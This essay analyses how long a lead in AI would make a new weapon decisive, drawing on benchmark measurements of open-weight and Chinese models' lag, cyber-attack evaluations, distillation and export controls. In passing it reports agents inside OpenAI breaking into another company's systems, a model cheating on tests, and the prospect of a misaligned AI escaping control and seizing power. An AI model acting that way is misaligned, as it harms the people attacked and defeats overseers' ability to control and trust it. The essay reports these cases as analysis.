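# How Long a Lead in AI Would Make a New Technology Decisive

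## What does it mean for a lead in AI to make a technology decisive?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and their competitors tend to match them some months later. The delay hardly matters for most purposes, but it could matter a great deal if AI becomes good enough to invent weapons, because whoever has the best AI might then have a weapon that nobody else can yet copy or counter. Strategists and AI researchers disagree about how long a lead someone would need to win outright.

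The leader is the company, state or AI system with the most capable AI at the time, and the defenders are everyone who would have to resist its new weapon. If the leader gets a working design for the weapon in January, and the defenders' AI could not produce the same design until June, the effect of that five-month lead depends first on the weapon. If it is a program for breaking into computers, the leader can run it immediately, and the defenders may face it until June with nothing comparable of their own. If it is a missile interceptor, the leader still has to build factories and test the interceptor, which could easily take years, and by then the defenders' AI will have long since passed the leader's January level.

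Disease is harder to defend against. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Defenders might therefore still have most of their work to do after they have designed a vaccine.

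The defenders also don't have to wait until June to start work, since they might hear of the weapon from a spy or from its first victims. A countermeasure is anything that removes most of the weapon's effect, such as a software patch, air filters or a rival weapon. It may be much easier to design than the weapon was, or it may be harder. So a five-month lead in AI can leave the defenders without a countermeasure for much less than five months, or for much more.

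### Better, deadlier or decisive

A technology is decisive if it lets its owner settle a conflict lastingly before the other side can counter the technology, a standard that many impressive technologies don't meet.

Having better technology is not enough to make a lead decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electric light. Even a large military advantage can fail to be decisive. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, as well as North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody stands to gain much by subduing it,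 as Mateusz partly concedes. Still, these cases show that superiority may not secure the result without more effort or losses than the stronger side will accept.

A technology can also be very destructive without being decisive. If two states can each destroy the other, neither can use its weapons to win. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction, because the winner may also have to be safe from attack, now and later. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore counts a military advantage as decisive only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Surprise is not enough either, because it wears off. The first Soviet satellite shocked the United States in October 1957, but the Americans had their own in orbit within four months.

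The atomic bomb of 1945 was superior, destructive and surprising, and for four years only the United States had it, but people still argue over whether it was decisive. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group, one participant held that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities immediately and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, its army and most of its industry in 1941 and 1942. On that view, American bombers would first have had to get past Soviet air defences, and the loss of a few cities would probably have led the Red Army to advance across the rest of Europe. The disagreement is about how many bombs there were and whether they would have reached their targets, and hardly at all about how good the design was.

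### One technology, or the whole world

The standard term in this debate, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the definition that Mateusz quotes, this is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its owner to achieve "complete world domination". The claim that AI could yield a decisive technology is narrower. It concerns a single technology, whereas Bostrom counts all of an actor's advantages, including money and organisation. It also concerns a single conflict, such as a war over one island.

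Neither claim implies the other. A state could win a regional war with one new weapon and still be far from ruling the world. It could also accumulate many moderate advantages, none decisive alone, until no other state could resist it. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, made the single-technology claim before a US Senate subcommittee, warning of the "sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". The catalogue in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, includes both kinds of advantage. Cyber attacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate would be a single technology. Automating key industries would give a state more of everything, which is a concern even for someone who doubts that a wonder weapon will emerge.

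A lead in AI and a decisive technology are both relative to what the other side has. As noted on the EA Forum, an army that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 would lose to a modern one. The defenders' AI therefore matters as much as the leader's.

Both also have to last. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks what good it is to reach advanced AI a year or two before a rival if the winner then stands by while the rival catches up. The legal paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise objects that American policy assumes a temporary advantage in speed will become a permanent position. Some advocates of racing answer, as Amadori and colleagues explain, that the winner would use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force. By that reasoning, the lead has to be long enough for the leader to act on it, and a leader unwilling to act gains much less.

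### Lag and gap

The lag is the time between the leader's AI reaching some level of ability and another AI reaching the same level. The capability gap is the difference in ability between two AI systems on the same date. People often confuse the two, but one can grow while the other shrinks.

A lead in AI that stays constant in time can still grow in ability. Similarly, if two cars leave a traffic light five seconds apart and accelerate identically, the second stays five seconds behind while the distance between them grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an agreement between rival powers to pause AI, illustrates this effect with numbers. It measures AI ability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI itself, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, moving from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the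 first half of the scale and only 3 for the second. Progress speeds up because computing power keeps growing and better models accelerate the research that produces better models.

If a second developer follows the leader's path exactly, six months later, Gan's equations put it 0.06 behind when the leader is at 0. After a year the leader is at about 0.29 and the follower at 0.10, a gap of roughly 0.2. At month 18 the leader reaches 1 and the follower 0.29. The gap is now about 0.7, twelve times what it was at the start, although the lag is still six months. Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario rather than estimates, and nobody knows how much a tenth of that scale is worth in a fight. But with a constant lag, the gap would widen on any curve that bends upwards.

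The opposite can happen on a test that the best models have nearly mastered. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Models near the top of an exam score about the same on it, even if their abilities differ elsewhere. This helps reconcile two assessments from April 2026. According to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Stanford report found almost nothing left of the American advantage. In the same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released models. The two findings can both be right, since a small difference in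 scores may still take eight months to close.

Gan also distinguishes catch-up time, how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In the model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because most of the follower's progress came from absorbing the leader's ideas, and there is less and less to absorb once the leader stops.

A side can also fall behind without losing. Gan works through a case in which both sides agree to pause for three years, and the follower secretly continues from the first day while the leader waits the full term. The follower overtakes the leader, but after restarting, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it while it lasted.

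### Whose lead over whom

"The" AI lag is really several lags, and they can be of very different lengths.

- From the leading company to the second company. The two may well be in the same country, and may answer to the same government.
- From the United States to China. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind.
- From closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. This lag matters most to people whom the closed developers cannot or will not serve.
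- From unreleased models to released ones. AI companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a good deal could happen there without anyone outside seeing it.
- From the best model to the one a hospital or ministry actually uses. Budgets, procurement rules and old software set this lag as much as AI research does. According to Kyle Chan, Chinese policy aims less at the most advanced AI than at getting AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, so a country could trail at the frontier and still do better here.

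A single published figure often combines several of these. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with publicly released American models. The eight months are therefore partly a lag between countries and partly a lag between closed and open models, and they exclude anything American companies had not yet released.

Which lag matters depends on who the leader is. If the leader is a state, the relevant lag is between the best systems that rival governments can obtain, including unreleased ones. The lag between the United States and China is the natural starting point, but a small country with no AI company of its own may have to rely on open-weight models, in which case their lag applies instead.

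If the leader is a company acting on its own behalf, most of its potential opponents, quite possibly including its own government, can use only models that have been released. The second-place company may be the only other organisation with a model close to the leader's, so the gap between the top two companies matters far more than a gap between the top two states would.

The hardest case is a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control might take that place for itself. Its developer would then be one of the defenders. The developer may have thousands of equally capable copies of the misaligned model, but people may not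 be able to trust them. The lag that matters is therefore how far the best system people still have reason to trust, perhaps an older model or a competitor's, is behind the misaligned one. In the Hugging Face incident that Chan and colleagues describe, agents running inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems, so an outsider had to defend against them.

Hospitals attacked with a new weapon have to rely on the defences they have, whoever leads in AI. A rival laboratory that is only one month behind does little to protect them unless its model reaches them in time.

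### Two intuitions about a short lead

Many people find it obvious that rivals of nearly equal power keep one another in check. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) lays out the case for this view before arguing against it: progress is continuous and shared by many projects, so there are always others only slightly less powerful than the front-runner, and they can band together. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) likewise predicts that AIs just below the leader will be able to resist it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to picture some level that beats every level below it, including the one just before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is at least as plausible that no single step is decisive, and that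 a decisive advantage means having level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. Some tasks may also stay hard at any level. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Others think a lead of a few months could be enough if progress gets fast enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks states and companies place on each other work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. According to their paper, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold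 within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, no other bottleneck appeared, and the returns to that research stayed near the levels the paper cites from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated them from historical data. At that pace, a five-month lag would equal about four years of AI progress at today's rate, although weapons might not improve as fast as the AI that designs them.

These two views differ more over how quickly a gap can open than over how big it must be. The months mattered to Aschenbrenner because they might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. That gap is much like the one between levels 30 and 15 that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had in mind, but they doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. The January weapon raises a separate worry, which their comparison of levels does not settle. A weapon design could become possible at level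 20 and do its damage before defenders at level 19 can deploy a countermeasure.

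## How far behind the leader are other AI systems?

In 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were about as capable as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. The top American companies were often only weeks apart, while models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by about a year. All these figures come from test scores, and a different rule for comparing the scores can easily change a gap by two or three months.

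Researchers measure a lag by finding when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score on the same test. If an open-weight model scores 60 percent in June, and the best closed model first reached 60 percent in February, the lag is four months, however high the closed model scores by June.

### One scale for general ability

An AI model may trail the leader by different amounts on different tests. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines scores from many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a statistical model to all the scores, which puts AI models on a single scale of general ability even if they have few tests in common. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

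In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been three months behind the frontier on average since January 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag looks surprisingly short.

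It also looks short compared with the general pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

The explanation is mostly how Epoch AI treats near-ties. Epoch AI calculates the lag for each day and averages the results. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, even though it may well still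 be the weaker model.

Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raised the average lag from four months to six. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since the gap could be as small as 7 points, which is six months at 14 points a year. Six months is the safer figure for defenders trying to reproduce a weapon design, because they need to be sure their model can do the work.

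Averages also hide large differences in lag between models of nearly the same ability. On April 20, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which has 151.0 points in the scores Epoch AI used to estimate the frontier's growth. No model had scored that high before Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. Four days later another Chinese company, DeepSeek, released V4 Pro, which has 149.2 points. GPT-5 had passed that score in August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind.

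The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, which is about the uncertainty of each score. But the frontier barely moved between August and mid-November 2025, so this small gap puts one model three and a half months further behind than the other. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was about eight months behind fits the ECI well, but it applies only to V4 Pro, which was not China's best model.

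A lag also grows by a day every day until the trailing side releases a better model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about four and a half months behind when it came out in July 2026. By the end of August, no Chinese model had scored higher, and the lag had reached six months. Studies that compare release dates therefore measure the lag at its shortest.

### Hacking

General ability may be a poor guide to a particular weapon. Hacking is the dangerous skill for which there are the most measurements, partly because a tester can check automatically whether a break-in worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

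One of the study's two parts consists of 70 tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the eight hardest would usually require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

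The other part uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

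AISI concluded from these results that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. It had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the cyber ranges because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall on them for lack of long-term planning rather than lack of hacking skill. But the reason for stalling matters little to anyone who wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack, so the longer lag on the ranges is more relevant to them.

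GLM-5.2 had also caught up with models from just before an unusually large advance. The advance came in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump. CAISI similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

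Kimi K3 came closer, but how close depends on the test. British and American testers examined it together in July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their main benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw for an attack, and earns partial credit for getting part of the way. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models were able to run any code they liked on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

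These percentages measure a capability gap, and converting them into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 32 percent. The Last Ones gives a better idea of the lag. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and Anthropic had announced that model only in April.

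Kimi K3 was about three months behind in completing the attack at least once. It was further behind in completing it reliably, since the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. A leader who wants to disable an enemy's defences at a set time needs that reliability, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success.

Open-weight models made the spring's jump roughly half a year later. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model could build complete, sophisticated exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent estimate is close to theirs. In October 2026, Barry used a version of the ECI that covers only hacking and, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months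 behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared.

The most recent comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), used new ranges that AISI had built with stronger security. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them as a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. On three of the new ranges, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

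Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four or five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July. The true lag may be a little longer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks. If Mythos Preview would have done equally well on the new ranges, closed models had reached this level by April, and open-weight models took six or seven months to match them.

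AISI's figures on hacking suggest that open-weight models have been catching up since 2025, whereas Epoch AI's figures on general capabilities suggest that they have fallen slightly further behind. Both could be true, since hacking is only one skill among many. But both changes are small enough that the timing of a few releases could explain them, so it would be rash to extend either trend into 2027.

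### Companies, countries and home computers

The lag between the United States and China has varied widely. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came only about a month after the first American model to reach its score on the ECI. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Kimi K2 Thinking was nearly seven months behind on the ECI.

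Epoch AI's published scores allow a summer 2026 comparison of all the main developers except OpenAI and Anthropic, which held the top places. The last column gives the time since the first release of any model that scored at least as high.

| Developer | Highest-scoring model | Release date in 2026 | ECI score | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | July 16 | 157.3 | 4½ |
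| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | 157.1 | 5½ |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2 | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | August 12 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro, August version | August 13 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | 155.2 | 6 |

The lags are imprecise. Kimi K3's score could plausibly be as low as 154.7, which would make its lag about seven months, or as high as 159.7, which would make it less than three. Even so, the three Chinese companies were no further behind than Google, xAI and Meta. The American lead at that time belonged to two companies, and a US government that couldn't use their models would have had little or no advantage over China.

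OpenAI and Anthropic were very close. In late May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored lower than a model OpenAI had released almost three months earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored higher than any OpenAI model. Anthropic could hardly have closed a three-month gap in twelve days, so it must already have had the stronger model, or most of it, when it appeared to be behind. Lags of this size between companies may reflect their release schedules more than their abilities.

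Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also close in hacking ability. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a hacking test, in three of ten runs, and within weeks GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten, as Axios reported in early May. With so few runs, a difference of one is not meaningful.

Google drew nearer to the frontier in October, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points. It tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, just behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The frontier jumped again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 points (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That was 8 points more than Gemini 4 Argon had scored three weeks earlier, the same gap that separated the best open-weight models from the frontier in the spring. The record is also about 6 points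 above the straight line that the frontier had followed until the summer, so converting points into months at the old rate of 14 points a year may now overstate the lags.

No company has stayed in front for long by these measures. OpenAI's GPT-4 has held the top score longer than any other model since the beginning of 2023, at about eleven and a half months. It was released in March 2023 and led until February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by only 0.3 points. The frontier was advancing more slowly in those years, at about 6 points a year among models without the reasoning method, so a long lead mattered less than it would now. Between September 2024 and the end of August 2026, no model stayed on top for more than three and a half months.

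A company can lead for longer than any one of its models if it releases a better model before a rival overtakes it. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model for seven months, from April to November 2025, with four successive models. It led again for six months from December 2025. These periods are probably a better guide than the three and a half months to how long a leader might have to act, because a leader developing a weapon would also keep improving its AI.

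The lag between frontier models and those that run on home computers is the longest of the common lags. Open-weight models are often far too large for an ordinary machine, and few people who download them could run them without renting data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

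More recent scores are consistent with that. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on a high-end gaming card once compressed, came out in April 2026 with 145 points. The frontier had passed that score almost exactly a year earlier. That lag would matter to a clinic or a small water company that had to defend itself with the computers it already owned, perhaps because an attack had cut its internet connection, though it may not matter to a government with its own data centres.

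### Why the true lags may be longer or shorter

The largest uncertainty comes from unreleased models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking came out nearly seven months after o3's release, but ten and a half months after its announcement. If the December version was about as good as the released one, measuring from the release date understates the lag by almost four months.

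Mythos Preview is a similar case. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, and it has no score in the data behind the table above. If a company uses its own model before selling it, the delay in release adds to its lead over everyone who relies on released models, but not over a rival that waits equally long.

Public benchmarks can also make trailing models look better than they are. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, which raises the score faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

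*How far behind are open models?* tried to measure the effect by comparing open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. It records how long after a closed model reaches a score an open model matches it. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The method needs judgement, because few benchmarks include every model, and the first model able to reach a score may never have been tested. The results rest on only about 110 such comparisons, and the private and public benchmarks may cover different skills.

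Still, a difference of about four months is as large as Epoch AI's whole estimate, and it is consistent with some other results. Open-weight models trailed by about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, which Epoch AI built itself and reported on in September 2026. AISI also uses its own tasks, which should be harder to train for than public ones, so its estimate of 4 to 7 months is probably less affected by this problem. A new kind of weapon would have no public benchmark for either side to practise on, so the lag on private tests seems the better guide.

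Cheating also raises scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model did this in tests by the AI security company Irregular. Closed models can also cheat, so it is hard to tell whether cheating makes the measured lag longer or shorter. Cheating mostly makes any single score less trustworthy, particularly when the testers have not read through what the model did.

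Other problems make trailing models look weaker than they are. To find out how much a model can do, testers have to give it suitable tools, clear instructions and enough attempts, which researchers call elicitation. AISI did not tailor its set-up to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Users can also download the weights and train the model further, so a version adapted for hacking may do better than the one AISI tested.

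AISI compared models at an equal number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), not at equal cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with a Claude model. The extra attempts could make up for some unreliability, but they would not help with a step that the DeepSeek model can never complete.

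In their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards, which would otherwise have blocked some of the hacking, to measure the models' full ability. That is the right comparison if the leader is the company that made the model, since the company can also switch off the safeguards. A defender with an ordinary subscription can't, and may get more help with some legitimate security work from a weaker model that doesn't refuse.

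Finally, a developer may deliberately make its model worse at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the model's weights. AISI still found the model level with Claude Mythos 5, so either the removal had little effect or Moonshot could have released something more dangerous. In the second case, the lag in hacking that AISI measured is longer than the lag between what the companies can do. Moonshot, or a government with power over it, might then be able to train a better hacking model than the one anyone can download.

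## What keeps the lag short, and what could lengthen it?

A follower doesn't have to rediscover everything the leader knows. It can read published research, hire people who worked for the leader, steal files, or train its own model on answers from the leader's model. It can also wait, because reaching any given level of ability takes less computing power every year. The leader can try to block some of these routes and try to extend its lead by using more chips or having AI do its research.

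### Papers, people and theft

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army researcher Kyle Dotterrer compares AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for nearly a century, but only nine countries have built one, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI developers have also published many of their most important ideas, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the chips that run those models are much easier to buy than enriched uranium.

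Knowing that something works helps others reproduce it, even without a full description. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

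Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If so, a lag of four to seven months leaves only one to four months for working out what the leader did, and copying alone could hardly shorten the lag much.

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, but this probably helps leaders at least as much as followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Chinese companies also depend less on people trained abroad than they once did. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's R1 model studied at Chinese universities, and almost half studied nowhere else, according to an analysis that the Modern War Institute essay cites.

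Theft could be much faster, because someone who steals a finished model can run it immediately. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outsiders produced adapted versions within weeks. American companies have since spent heavily to protect their weights, but followers have found a way to learn from a model without stealing it.

### Learning from the leader's model

In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they can also do it with a competitor's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

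Anthropic competes with these companies, but US security agencies have made the same accusation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named the same companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and considerably shortened their development times.

Besides supplying answers, the stronger model can show its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data and grade the weaker model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the think tank CNAS. Grading matters most for difficult tasks, because almost any program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works properly after being rewritten in another programming language.

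Followers can also react quickly. MiniMax was distilling an older Anthropic model when Anthropic released a new one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model.

Nobody knows how many months distillation takes off the lag. Measuring that directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS thinks would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The amount of data is suggestive, though. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges Anthropic found contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. One company's share, a third of that, would be 8 to 21 times as much data as DeepSeek used to teach R1 to imitate good solutions.

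Epoch AI tentatively concludes, from less direct evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A small distilled model loses much of the original's ability. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. A distilled model nearly as large as the part of R1 that is active at any moment scored 62.1 percent, and a very small one scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, which would help explain why open models lag further behind on private tests.

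Distillation can't put a follower ahead of the leader, since the follower needs a better model to learn from. It also can't start until the follower has access to that model.

### The falling cost of repeating a result

Followers would catch up with any fixed level of ability even if they copied nothing from the leader's models. According to the Modern War Institute essay, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, if training a model with some dangerous skill costs $900 million today, it will cost $300 million in a year and $100 million in two. A developer that can spend only $100 million will then have the skill two years after the leader.

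*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. The same improvements also have a performance effect, in which the leader's $900 million buys a much better model than before. Cheaper training therefore spreads existing capabilities, but the biggest spender can still reach new ones first.

By this arithmetic, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about two years behind, or one year if its own computing power also tripled annually. The measured lags are shorter. Distillation and copying probably explain some of the difference. Another reason is that followers trail by less in the computing power they use for training than in total spending.

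*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how falling costs affect governments' efforts to keep a capability away from dangerous actors. In its framework, each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, even if the policy against them stays the same.

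Suppose the $900 million skill is worth $500 million to a hostile state, $150 million to a company and $10 million to a criminal gang. The state would want to buy it within the first year and the company within the second, but the gang would wait until early in the fifth. If a government introduced controls that tripled the cost, all three would wait one year longer. Controls that doubled it would delay them by about seven and a half months.

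That is why Sytsma expects export controls and similar measures to delay other actors for only a limited time. The number of actors a government has to watch also keeps growing, and the government may eventually be unable to afford enforcement. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences and to control what an attacker needs besides AI. A leader's monopoly on a weapon design would erode in the same way, which would help defenders who want to study the design but hurt them if the next buyer is another attacker.

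### Chips and export controls

The leaders' clearest advantage is computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's figures. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More chips let a company train larger models and run more of the experiments it uses to find better algorithms.

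The United States has tried to preserve this advantage by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but there are several ways around the restrictions.

- Smuggling. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.
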